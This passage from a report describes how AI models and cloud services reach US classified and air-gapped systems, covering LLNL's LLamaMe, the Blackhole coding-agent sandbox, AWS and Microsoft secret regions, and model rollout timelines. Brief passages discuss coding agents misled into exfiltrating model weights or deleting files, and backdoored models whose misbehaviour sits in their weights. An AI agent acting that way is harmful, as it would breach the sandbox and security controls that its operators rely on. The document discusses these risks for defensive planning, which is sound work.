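| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 15 to 20 months | At least 7 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | April to October 2025 | 4 to 10 months | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Less than 6 months |
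| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 to 8 months | Less than 6 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 to 8 months | Not listed there |

The air gap explains little of this lag, since models of this size can cross it within hours. LLNL announced Llama 3.3 70B for the Collaboration Zone and the classified side in the same bulletin. In October 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it was not yet available on LLamaMe in any zone, even those with an internet connection.

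Venezuela's slides point to hardware and staff time instead. In March 2025 the team was asking whether it could support more than one model, and noted that GPU nodes were expensive. By October its list of next steps included trying to keep up with new language models. The 15 to 20 months for Llama 3.1 8B also reflect low demand, because the classified side already had a much larger model and little reason to hurry for a small one.

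Isolation may still contribute indirectly to users' delays. A user outside can rent a new model from a cloud provider until the local service offers it. On the classified side, LLamaMe is the laboratory's general offering, so users have to wait for it to add the model.

### Approving a model before it enters

Users who need a different model can run one themselves on LLNL's compute nodes. LLNL treats this as a fallback and makes the user responsible for checking that the laboratory permits the model and continues to permit it. In its guide, LLNL tells users to identify the model's exact version and source, then examine its country of origin, file format, training data and licence. If anything is unclear, they have to stop and ask a security officer.

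A model's country of origin can rule it out. The Department of Energy forbids DeepSeek's models, including the open-weight ones, on its equipment and on any device that can reach its network. LLNL also warns that an apparently acceptable model may have been trained on the output of a forbidden one. This would be hard for users to check because developers often say little about their training data.

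The file format matters because some model files can run code. PyTorch's older ".pt" files use a Python storage format that can run code when loaded, and LLNL rates them high risk. It rates safetensors files low risk because they store the model's numbers without executable code. GGUF, a format popular for running models on smaller machines, falls in between because it can include templates that other software interprets.

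LLNL describes a closer examination for models than for the ordinary packages in its daily mirror, for which it mentions no approval step. An AI lab could adopt the rule on file formats with very little effort, and it would reduce the risk of sabotage as well as theft. The rule would not detect a model whose developers had trained it to misbehave in particular situations, because that behaviour would be in the weights.

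### What classified users go without

Livermore's unclassified users can reach commercial models from companies such as OpenAI through a laboratory gateway called LivAI. Each person gets up to $500 of use a year and can ask for more for a project. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) labels these models "CUI only", so users can send them controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. The main exception is Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer, which runs OpenAI models on a classified network for all three weapons laboratories (Werner, 2025, *Los Alamos Puts OpenAI Models to Work on Venado Supercomputer*).

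The history of GitLab Duo, a coding assistant, gives some idea of the restriction's drawbacks. It suggests, explains and repairs code inside the website where programmers store it, and it can work with different language models. LLNL introduced GitLab Duo in the Collaboration Zone in January 2025 and presented the option to run the model locally, without the internet, as one of its advantages.

In *Duo*, Consolati (2025) told users that the pilot had started with a small local model, Mistral 7B, and switched to GPT-4o in Microsoft's government cloud because Mistral 7B's answers were not good enough. Consolati also judged the cloud cheaper than buying new hardware or taking nodes away from other work. At that point, only the Collaboration Zone could use the cloud model. For the Restricted Zone, the team planned to run Mixtral 8x22B on a local machine. They expected it to be better than Mistral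 7B but worse than GPT, and asked users whether that would be good enough.

The local model was apparently adequate only for a short time. LLNL extended the assistant to the Restricted Zone (bulletin 581), then replaced Mixtral there with GPT-4o in an approved cloud, citing better performance and accuracy (bulletin 582). In both unclassified zones, staff tried a local model and moved to a commercial one once they could. They could not do the same on the classified side, and in March 2025 Consolati listed the classified version of the assistant under "later". LLNL's *LC GitLab Duo Pilot* limits the initial pilot to the two unclassified zones.

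The comparison dates from early 2025. Livermore has since added open-weight models that are stronger than Mixtral, but commercial models have improved too, so the preference found then doesn't establish how large the gap is today. Programmers doing classified work can also connect their own code editors to LLamaMe, which gives them some of the same help without GitLab's built-in features.

### Coding agents in a sandbox

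A coding agent does more than an assistant, using a language model to carry out a task in many steps by editing files and running commands. An agent might delete files without permission or upload them to the internet. LLNL cites both risks as reasons for Blackhole, a sandbox it announced after March 2026, which can run OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and other agents.

The Blackhole sandbox limits which files an agent can access and where it can send data. The user chooses the folders the agent may work in, which cannot include the top level of the user's storage. By default, the agent can connect to only two services, LivAI and LLamaMe, which supply the language models. Anyone who needs another address must ask the security officers to approve it for a named user or group. LLNL advises users to download code and packages before they start, or to fetch anything they forgot through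 a second window outside the sandbox.

LLNL does not say whether Blackhole runs on the classified side. The design would allow it, because LLamaMe has an address there and an agent could use gpt-oss-120b in place of a commercial model. In the announcement, LLNL refers to Livermore Computing's systems in general and tells users to name the machine or network when they request an exception. But its advice about downloading files assumes a connected machine, and LivAI is not allowed to receive classified data, so LLNL probably wrote the announcement mainly for unclassified users.

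The design is useful to AI labs either way. Their researchers rely heavily on coding agents, and an agent with access to model weights and an open internet connection could send the weights out by mistake or because an attacker misled it. Allowing connections only to approved addresses blocks the simplest route. It leaves open the connection to the language model, through which an agent using LivAI sends parts of the user's code to an outside provider. A lab would avoid this by running its own model inside the boundary, as happens at Livermore when an agent uses only LLamaMe.

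The sandbox restricts only the agent. The user can still open a second window and copy files anywhere the machine's ordinary rules allow, so Blackhole protects against accidents and misled agents much better than against a dishonest employee.

### Machine-learning projects on El Capitan

Livermore publishes more about machine learning on El Capitan when the subject is unclassified. For ElMerFold, scientists used El Capitan and Tuolumne to predict the structures of more than 41 million proteins. The predictions became training data for OpenFold3, an open-source model that predicts protein structures. Training a model partly on earlier predictions is called self-distillation.

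According to LLNL, to run so many predictions, the developers wrote faster routines for the AMD processors and reduced the memory needed by LBANN, the neural-network software that was also among El Capitan's acceptance tests. They kept the prediction model running on each node so it didn't have to be reloaded for every protein. They also moved some file reading and writing to El Capitan's dedicated storage units, called Rabbits, and compressed the data as it passed through.

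LLNL's account gives no dates for the runs, but the project would have been far harder once El Capitan was isolated. Protein structures are usually stored as text, so reviewers could accept the format. But at one minute per file, a single reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need about 340 years to read 41 million files.

Another Livermore team, Menon and colleagues, is using open machines to develop language models that help programmers move code to new supercomputers and find out why it runs slowly. LLNL reports that the team began on Tuolumne and then received 700,000 node-hours on three machines at other Department of Energy laboratories. The extra capacity lets them use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Livermore could transfer a finished model to its classified systems in the same way as a downloaded one, so programmers there could use it without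 the researchers working on those systems.

There is less public evidence of work on classified data. One piece is E5-Mistral 7B, an embedding model that appears in LLamaMe's classified list but in neither unclassified one. Embedding models turn passages of text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. People mostly use them to search documents, so the model's presence suggests that classified users are building search tools for secret reports.

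Livermore has described a tool of this type, RAGged LLaMa. A user uploads documents, and the software extracts and stores their text. When the user asks a question, the software finds the relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. Venezuela notes that the underlying software can run offline and that data stays on Livermore's network when the model comes from LLamaMe. According to Westlund, Livermore was offering the tool to individual projects by April 2026, but it has not published which zones those projects were in or how accurate the answers were.

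Document search suits an isolated network better than training a model for use elsewhere, because its inputs and outputs can both stay inside.

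## What AWS and Microsoft disclose about operating classified regions

Livermore runs its isolated machines for its own staff, whereas AWS and Microsoft have to reproduce a whole commercial cloud behind an air gap and keep it up to date, even though many of the people who write its software work outside it. Both companies employ separate teams of engineers with security clearances to install and repair that software. In November 2026, AWS had Impact Level 6 approval for 79 services in its Secret cloud, fewer than half the number approved for unclassified military use in its public US regions.

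AWS and Microsoft explain little on their product pages about how updates cross the air gap. Their job postings are more informative, because the companies have to describe the work well enough to attract people who can do it.

### A second copy of the cloud

When a customer starts a virtual machine in a public cloud, the provider's control software checks who the customer is, finds a server with room and starts the machine. It relies on other services to do this, including one that turns names into network addresses and one that issues certificates, the small signed files computers use to prove their identity to each other. In an ordinary region, some calls to these services may go to another part of the provider's network. Those calls would fail in a classified region, so the provider has to install a separate copy of everything the control software depends on.

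AWS groups its regions into partitions. According to AWS's *Partitions*, each partition has its own identity system, and credentials from one do not work in another. Features that copy data or link networks between regions also work only within a partition. Someone who stole an employee's password for the public cloud could not use it to log in to a classified region, even if they could reach one.

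AWS's free software development kit lists four isolated partitions, named aws-iso, aws-iso-b, aws-iso-e and aws-iso-f, without giving their classification levels. A 2024 copy of the kit kept by Google's Chromium browser project shows two US regions in aws-iso and one in aws-iso-b. AWS had two Top Secret regions and one Secret region at the time, so aws-iso is probably the Top Secret partition and aws-iso-b the Secret one.

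In a 2026 job notice for a director of its classified data centres, AWS said they have no physical or logical connection to its commercial networks. This rules out sending both kinds of traffic through the same equipment and separating them only with software. Microsoft's government clouds similarly have their own data centres, network fibre and staff of US citizens, Redmond Channel Partner (2021) reported when the Top Secret regions opened. Microsoft's three Secret regions are more than 500 miles apart.

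Customers reach the regions over private lines, which AWS sells as Direct Connect and Microsoft as ExpressRoute. The lines run from a customer's own classified network, so one connection can serve many people. For example, according to AWS, a Navy research centre set up a virtual desktop in 2020 that let any terminal on the Pentagon's Secret network use the centre's part of the AWS Secret region. Amazon's *Data Center Infrastructure and Network Operations*, a recruitment page for the classified regions, describes a network team that builds the systems that give staff remote access from secure operations facilities. It also describes a team that runs a name service for the air-gapped regions.

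Neither company explains where the certificates come from. A classified region cannot get them from a public issuer over the internet, so it must have an internal source for its own services. AWS's two certificate services, Certificate Manager and Private Certificate Authority, lack Impact Level 6 approval, so military customers in the Secret region probably use certificates from their own agency or run their own issuing software.

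AWS also needed some new hardware for its classified regions. Dave Levy, who heads its public-sector business, told the company's 2025 conference that this included new cryptographic modules, specialised network connections and custom hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing encryption keys (machine transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). For Secret-West, engineers also had to keep two regions synchronised across the continent while both were in use. Levy was speaking to customers and gave no designs or measurements, so the talk shows which parts AWS found hard but not how well its solutions work.

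### How an update reaches a classified region

Neither company publishes the whole route that a software fix takes into a classified region. The notices and product announcements cover most of it, and we have to infer the rest. Suppose an AWS developer fixes a bug in SageMaker, the company's service for training and running machine-learning models.

The developer probably works on the unclassified side and builds the same package that the public regions will use. This is an inference from Amazon's notices, which describe cleared engineers working with "commercial partners" and with the teams that own each service. That arrangement would make little sense if the classified side had its own version of everything. Microsoft also shares at least some development between the two sides. *Senior Software Engineer*, a notice for its air-gapped AI team, says the team builds services for both air-gapped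 and commercial clouds.

The package then has to cross the gap. Microsoft sells a service for this, Azure Data Transfer, which can move software from its unclassified government cloud to Azure Government Secret. According to Microsoft (2023), the customer drags a file into a web page, filters inspect the contents, and hardware enforces a one-way transfer. AWS has a service called Diode, which is approved for its unclassified government regions and its Secret region. The name suggests another one-way link, since a diode lets current through in one direction. Both services are for customers, and the companies probably use something similar for their own updates, but they don't disclose it.

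Programs are harder to filter than documents. A filter can rebuild a picture from its pixels and discard anything hidden in the original file, and Microsoft expects engineers on its transfer team to work on "validating and transforming data" (Microsoft's *Site Reliability Engineer*). Rebuilding a program like this would risk breaking it, so for software the providers probably rely more on scanning for known threats and on digital signatures that show who built a package.

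Cleared engineers install the update once it arrives. Amazon Dedicated Cloud (ADC) is the part of AWS that runs the classified regions. Amazon's *ADC Engineer II, AI/ML ADC* describes a team that deploys SageMaker, Bedrock (which gives customers access to language models) and Rekognition (which analyses images) to air-gapped regions. When the team launches a new service, it handles everything from ordering the hardware to deploying the software. Microsoft's equivalent is the Silver team, which deploys and operates services in an air-gapped environment, "including the infrastructure for collaboration", according to Microsoft's *Senior Software Engineer* (2026). Engineers inside presumably can't use the company's ordinary chat and document systems, so somebody has to run separate ones for them.

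If the fix doesn't work, the developer who wrote it cannot look at the logs. Amazon expects the cleared team to search the logs and examine unusual measurements until they find the cause, so these engineers have to understand software that other people wrote. In its job notice for the AI team, Amazon tells applicants they will study each service's design and dependencies and be on call when something fails.

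Some faults will still need the software's developer to fix them. The notices don't explain how information about these faults gets out, but most likely a cleared engineer writes an unclassified description, which the developer uses to reproduce the problem outside. Amazon already does something similar for missing features. According to AWS, when a feature a customer needs isn't available in a classified region, an engineer sends the team that owns the service a written account of the effect on the customer. A description leaves out details the writer didn't recognise as important, and the developer may need those details to diagnose an obscure fault.

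Automation reduces the number of faults that reach this stage. In the notice for its transfer team, Microsoft asks for staged releases, in which a new version goes to a few machines first, and for a prepared way to restore the old version. Both are standard practice in public clouds, but they are more useful behind an air gap because a corrected version has to go through the whole transfer again, while the old one is already there.

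For an AI lab, the most useful feature of this arrangement is that the people who write the software don't operate it. A lab could let most of its engineers write software for the machines that hold its weights without giving them accounts on those machines. It would need a smaller group with access who can diagnose other people's code, and its researchers would have to accept slower repairs. This separation would suit a service that runs a finished model better than a training run, which researchers may want to inspect and adjust every day. It also offers little protection against an engineer who puts malicious code in an update, since the operators would install it.

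### Why AWS standardised the routine work

In April 2024 AWS set up a team called Region Reliability Engineering to take over some of the routine work in its classified regions. A job posting from a year later, Amazon's *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering* (2025), lists credential rotation, host maintenance and deployments among the tasks the team was standardising.

Credential rotation means replacing passwords, keys and certificates before they expire or leak. If an engineer misses one, a service may start rejecting requests from another that depends on it. Host maintenance means maintaining the physical servers, such as by installing security patches and replacing failed parts, usually after moving customers' work elsewhere. All cloud regions need this work, but AWS developed its automation in a connected cloud, and a tool that contacts a central system to fetch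 a new key or report its progress would have to work differently behind an air gap.

Amazon doesn't say why it created the team, but judging by the notice, each service's engineers had probably been doing these jobs in their own way, often by hand. The company wanted people who would find and eliminate frequent manual tasks and design procedures that work across many services and regions. One of the team's principles is "One Size Fits Most". Handling each service separately takes more work as the cloud grows. If both Secret regions ran all 79 approved services, rotating credentials separately for each service in each region would mean 158 jobs every time, not counting the Top Secret regions.

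AWS opened Secret-West 18 months after the team began work. A month later, it announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, including those in its Secret and Top Secret regions.

The post required a Top Secret clearance with a polygraph, but only a year's experience running Linux or similar systems. With good written procedures, less experienced staff could do the routine work and leave unusual faults to the engineers who know each service well. However, a mistake in a shared procedure can affect many services at once. The team's principles also include "Do No Harm".

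AI labs would face the same problem on a smaller scale. A lab that isolated its most valuable models would need to replace credentials and patch servers inside the boundary without its usual online tools. The lab would do better to automate those jobs before isolating the system than to discover them one at a time afterwards.

### How many services the classified regions have

The companies' public figures give a rough measure of service parity, meaning how closely the services in a classified region match those in the public ones. Some of the figures below count every service offered, while others count only those the Defense Department has approved at Impact Level 6. The approval counts for 2023 and 2026 are tallies of the entries in each company's list.

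| Date | Classified cloud | Services | What the figure covers | Unclassified comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Azure Secret | More than 35 | On offer | |
| August 2021 | Azure Secret | 73 | On offer | |
| August 2021 | Azure Top Secret | More than 60 | On offer at opening | |
| June 2022 | Azure Secret | More than 60 | Approved | |
| November 2023 | Azure Secret | 66 | Approved | 148 in Azure Government |
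| November 2026 | AWS Secret | 79 | Approved | 148 in AWS GovCloud, 170 in public US regions |

Azure Government and AWS GovCloud are the companies' unclassified clouds for government work. Their figures are counts of services approved at Impact Level 5, one level below Secret. Both counts are 148 by coincidence.

Azure Secret grew quickly at first. Microsoft announced more than 35 services for it in March 2020 and had roughly doubled the number by August 2021. Azure Top Secret opened with most of the services offered in the older Azure Secret, which suggests that Microsoft could reuse much of its earlier work.

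Growth in approvals then slowed. *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) put the number of approved services at more than 60. By November 2023, Microsoft listed 66, an increase of at most five in 17 months. Microsoft could offer a service to intelligence agencies before the Defense Department accepted it, so the earlier figure of 73 doesn't mean that services had disappeared.

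The 2023 list is too old to show what Azure Secret can do today, especially for AI. In 2023, Azure Machine Learning and Microsoft's services for recognising speech, analysing images and translating text were approved in the unclassified government cloud but not in the Secret one. Azure OpenAI, which provides OpenAI's models, was not listed for either cloud. By October 2025, Microsoft had added it to the list of services for its government clouds.

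AWS's *DoD CC SRG* is a more recent list of the services approved for military use. Of the 170 entries approved in the public US regions, 74 (44 per cent) are also approved in the Secret region. Of the 148 approved in GovCloud, 76 (51 per cent) are also approved in the Secret region. Some products have several entries. Amazon's managed database service, for instance, has one for each type of database.

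A machine-learning team would miss less than these percentages suggest. The Secret region has approval for virtual machines, storage, containers, encryption keys, logging, SageMaker and Bedrock. Several of the missing services would have little use on an isolated network, such as CloudFront, which speeds up websites by keeping copies around the world, and Amazon Connect, which runs call centres. The more serious gaps are in ready-made AI tools. AWS has approval in GovCloud but not in the Secret region for Rekognition, its transcription and translation services, and AgentCore, which helps customers run AI agents. A team could replace some of these with open models on its own virtual machines, but that would take more work.

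A missing approval also doesn't prove that a service is absent. Amazon's notice for its AI team mentions deploying Rekognition to air-gapped regions, so it may already run there for intelligence agencies, or AWS may only be planning it. AWS also doesn't list the Management Console, the website where customers control their services, as approved in the Secret region, but it is hard to imagine the region without one.

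Approval takes time because outsiders have to examine each new service. AWS says that members of the intelligence agencies and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorises cloud services for the military, evaluated 859 security controls for the Secret region's original approval. New services then join in batches, and an early batch contained 11. In November 2026 AWS was waiting for DISA to review two more services for the Secret region, while an independent assessor was examining a third, its AI coding tool Kiro. Services usually gain approval in the unclassified clouds first, but two services for live and streamed video and one for managing large data stores have approval only in the Secret region, perhaps because military customers asked for them there.

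A count of services also omits differences within each service. Bedrock's approval doesn't show which language models a Secret customer can use, and AWS treats model availability as a separate problem. In a 2026 notice, AWS made an engineer responsible for "Model Parity", which means working with AI model developers to package and test their models for GovCloud and the classified regions.

There is no comparable list for Top Secret. AWS's military list stops at the Secret region, and Microsoft tells customers to ask their account representative which services are approved in Azure Top Secret. The figure of more than 60 is over five years old.

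### How other companies' software gets in

Customers also want products that AWS and Microsoft don't make, such as databases, security scanners and mapping tools. In a public cloud, they can buy many of these from an online marketplace and start using them within minutes. The classified clouds have smaller marketplaces. AWS says its marketplace opened in the Secret region with 170 products from 30 vendors, extending one it already ran for the intelligence agencies. Azure Secret also includes marketplace products.

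AWS's job posting for the engineer who helps vendors enter the classified regions describes the main stages. The vendor gets credentials and an account, AWS reviews the product's design, and the two companies deploy it together. Some vendors have never worked in a classified environment, and their products may depend on the internet in ways nobody had reason to notice. For example, a program might check its licence with the vendor's server each time it starts, or download updates automatically. The engineer then has to help redesign the product.

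Even a simple tool can need changes to work in AWS's isolated partitions. Prowler, an open-source program that checks AWS accounts for unsafe settings, can scan every GovCloud region with a single option. But it has no built-in way to scan the isolated partitions, so users there have to enter the regions and services into a file by hand.

Approval usually takes longer than the engineering, if AWS's figures are right. AWS says classified security rules cause delays of 18 to 24 months in many cases. To shorten them, it extended a compliance programme to its Secret and Top Secret regions, with six outside firms that help vendors prepare. Some write and check the security documents. One of the six, Second Front, runs Game Warden, a platform that already has government approval, so a vendor that puts its product there can rely on the platform's safeguards and document only its own. AWS says the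 platform checks each product's security automatically and lets customers set their own limits on acceptable risk.

AWS says its partners have cut preparation for commercial AI companies from over a year to a few months. AWS has a commercial interest in this claim, and it doesn't name the AI companies, say how many there were or explain how it measured the time. The claim also covers only preparation. The product still needs accreditation, and the partners can't control how long that takes. AWS separately claims to cut the time from purchase to deployment by up to 60 per cent. In the best case, that would shorten a delay of 18 to 24 months to 7 to 10 months.

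The principle behind Game Warden is more credible than the figures, because it spares vendors repeated work. Sandia did much the same when it let staff build containers from approved components without seeking approval again. A frontier AI lab could approve a standard base for its isolated systems and then review only what each new tool adds. The lab would also avoid much of the 18 to 24 months, since it could set its own rules and wouldn't need a government official's signature.

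### Opening a Secret region to contractors

Until 2026, defence contractors generally had to buy computers for their own classified work and run them in their own secure buildings. On 30 June, AWS announced AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets contractors and some research institutions do this work in the same Secret cloud that the Defense Department uses (MeriTalk).

The contractor first needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees classified work at private companies. The agency applies the same framework that contractors already follow for their own classified computers. AWS then helps set up a private line from the contractor's secure building to the region. Northrop Grumman was the first to use the service, and AWS is offering up to $20 million in credits to attract others.

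Amazon says a contractor can set up a new classified environment in days, compared with months for buying and installing hardware. This is plausible for a company that already has its approval and private line, because the servers are in place. Getting the approval and the line could easily take a new customer longer than that, and Amazon doesn't say how long they take. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* repeats the estimate but attributes it to Levy, so it isn't independent support.

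It also reports that AWS spent years working on the service with the two defence agencies. AWS had been running a Secret region since 2017, so the delay was probably due more to agreeing who was responsible for contractors' data in a shared cloud than to the technology.

Sources differ on which region contractors can use. Amazon's announcement limits the service to Secret-East, while Mitchell's article, published the following month, names Secret-West. AWS may have extended the service in between, but its own announcement is better evidence of where it began.

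An AI lab could not simply rent space in a classified region for its commercial models, because the service is for classified work under government oversight and a company's model weights are not normally classified. A lab with a classified contract might qualify, but only for the work the contract covers.

Even customers who qualify can be hard to persuade. At AWS's 2025 conference, an official from Livermore recalled that colleagues had doubted the laboratory would ever use a commercial cloud, and that resistance was about ten times worse for classified work. The official won people over with small pilots instead of presentations. The official was AWS's guest and had good reason to be positive, so the remaining complaints deserve more attention than the praise. According to Kazuya's transcript, people at Livermore no longer objected that the cloud was too slow or insecure, but they still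 worried about cost and loss of control. The laboratory also expected to keep some computers on site for the foreseeable future, and the official said nobody had yet worked out how to combine them well with the cloud.

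## How long commercial AI models took to reach classified systems

OpenAI's GPT-4 went live in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud nearly 14 months after its public release, and the service then took at least eight more months to gain approval for general use. A year later, OpenAI delivered the weights of a newer model, o3, to Los Alamos within about six weeks of releasing it. Moving a model across an air gap is quick. Most of the time went to preparing the machines, getting official approval and, in 2026, arguing over contract terms.

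### The published dates

The relevant dates for each model are its public release, the day it started running in a classified environment, and the day an official accredited the system. Developers rarely publish all three. In the table, Maven is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Grok is xAI's model, and Gemini is Google's.

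| Model and classified system | Public release | On the classified side | Accreditation | Lag after public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Azure Top Secret | 14 March 2023 | Live on 2 May 2024 | None by 7 May 2024 | 415 days until live |
| GPT-4o, Azure Top Secret | 13 May 2024 | Not published | January to April 2025 | 8 to 11 months until accredited |
| o3, Venado | 16 April 2025 | Weights delivered in May 2025, running by 28 August 2025 | Not published | 15 to 45 days until delivery, at most 134 until running |
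| Claude Gov, national security agencies | None | In use by 6 June 2025 | Not published | Not applicable |
| Newer ChatGPT models and Grok, Maven | Versions not named | In use by 10 September 2026 | Not published | Unknown |
| Gemini, military classified networks | Version not named | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Only three rows give a lag, and all three are for OpenAI models. Most of the dates are for announcements, which can come well after the event. On 16 April 2025, *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) announced Microsoft's approval for Secret military work, but dated the approval to early February. An error of ten weeks is small compared with the lag for GPT-4 but would be most of the lag for o3. Nobody announces a failed installation or a model that an agency tested and rejected, so the published cases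 probably make the process look faster than it usually is.

### GPT-4 in Azure Government Top Secret

*Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that Microsoft spent about 18 months getting a language model to run fully separated from the internet. The work therefore began around November 2022, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, told Manson that the team wasn't sure how to do it at first. Microsoft called it the first major language model to run this way. That depends on what counts as major, because people could already run Meta's smaller Llama models on a disconnected computer.

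The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft also had to move what Manson describes as key elements that support the model. Neither Manson nor Microsoft lists them, but a commercial language model normally depends on software that verifies users, distributes requests among the GPUs, filters harmful content and keeps logs. Microsoft would have needed a local copy of all this software in its Top Secret region, which it had opened before there was much demand for running models of this size.

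Microsoft kept the model static, so its weights do not change in response to what people type. Chappell said this was because a model that learned from users' questions might later reveal them. About 10,000 people could in theory get access, and they would not all be cleared to see the same secrets. If an analyst on one programme asked about a secret source and the model learned from the question, it might reveal the secret to someone on another programme. Learning from such questions would also make the weights classified, and Microsoft could no longer treat them as a replaceable copy of a commercial product.

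The reports disagree about how strict this rule was. Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* said users could not train the model on new information because it was air-gapped. But in DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Chappell said agencies could fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples. An air gap doesn't prevent training, since the data and the GPUs can both be on the isolated network. Most likely, ordinary use left the shared model unchanged, but an agency could fine-tune its own version.

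A static model has no information about events after its training. A tool like Livermore's document search can make up for this by giving the model recent documents along with a question. A static model also has a security advantage that Microsoft did not mention. An operator can compare the installed file with the original at any time, and any difference means something has gone wrong.

GPT-4 went live on 2 May 2024, but only for testing. Chappell declined to predict when it would be accredited, because the government controlled that process. Approval came in early 2025, by which time OpenAI had a newer model. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reports that the approval covered 26 Microsoft products, including Azure OpenAI and Azure Machine Learning.

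Isolation explains only part of this wait. Phillips dates the Defense Department's approval of the same service for unclassified work to September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's public release. Approval for Secret work followed about five months later. Military users without any air gap therefore waited almost four-fifths as long as users on the Secret network. This comparison may understate the effect of isolation, because officials may have reused their unclassified review for the Secret one, which might have taken longer on its own.

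### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI on 30 January 2025, along with a plan to move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network. OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" in its own announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). The o-series models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Leaving the choice open let the laboratory install o3, which OpenAI released in April. If the contract had named only o1, the weights would have been at least five months old when they arrived.

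The most detailed public account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating didn't visit until January 2026, so his account is secondhand. The laboratory's announcements don't mention the delivery.

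The guards protected OpenAI's property on the way in. Livermore's procedures for incoming files are designed for files that aren't worth stealing, such as most Python packages, but this file was among the most valuable things OpenAI owned. Carrying it by hand kept it off any network that an attacker might be watching. Vox doesn't say whether OpenAI had encrypted the drives, or what happened to them after the installation. The file would be easier to steal from an unencrypted drive left in a cupboard than from the supercomputer.

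Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. They can see its answers without having the weights. It is less clear who can access the weights file. Venado's administrators presumably can, since somebody has to maintain its storage. OpenAI said that researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety and that there would be a selective review of how the laboratories used the model in nuclear security work, but it did not say whether those researchers could log in to Venado. It also said it would work with Microsoft, without explaining Microsoft's role.

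Sources disagree on when Venado changed networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published on 15 May, implies that the move was under way. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August and says the machine did general science until then. The laboratory's account is more reliable because it wrote the first article at the time, though a move that began in May could have finished in August.

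The announcement came 89 to 119 days after the delivery. In that time, staff had to install and test the model, and may have been moving the machine and getting approval. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has published how long each step took. The model could have been running for weeks before the announcement, so it started running at most 134 days after its public release.

Los Alamos avoided a longer wait because it already had the hardware. Its Venado supercomputer had opened in April 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining a CPU and a GPU. Venado had spent a year on unclassified research, as El Capitan did in its first months. Mark Chadwick, an associate director at the laboratory, said that it had always planned to move Venado to the secure network, and that the move happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

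Vox reports that the move cut off several scientific projects, which is a large part of why the laboratory wants two more machines, Mission and Vision. In April 2026, Vox expected both that summer, but in mid-July NNSA (2026) still described them as systems that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on it surprisingly fast.

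### Claude and its replacements

Anthropic took a different route, building versions of its Claude models only for national security customers. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced them on 6 June, when agencies were already using them in classified environments. These versions had no public release from which to measure a lag, and Anthropic did not say when an agency first installed one.

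By February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic repeated the claim in a legal complaint the next month, qualifying it with "reportedly". This seems to conflict with Microsoft's approvals a year earlier, which had made GPT-4o available to defence agencies with Top Secret work. Perhaps few military users had adopted it, or officials no longer considered it a frontier model. In either case, the approval had not made OpenAI's models part of everyday classified work, so a model can be accredited long before anyone relies on it.

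Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave itself six months to phase Claude out of its classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that replacing a model on such a network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer.

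On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with AWS, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added Oracle later that day. The agreements cover Secret and Top Secret networks, but the announcement was mainly a list of suppliers rather than a mass deployment. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still settling their contracts and that the Pentagon gave no dates for when their models would be available. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish which of them already had full authorisation.

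The best evidence that some of the replacements arrived is from September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was well placed to know which models were running, but his praise for Anthropic's rivals deserves little weight because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

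Google's timeline is the least complete. A source told Reuters that the company had signed a deal for classified use of its models shortly before the May announcement, but no installation date has been reported since.

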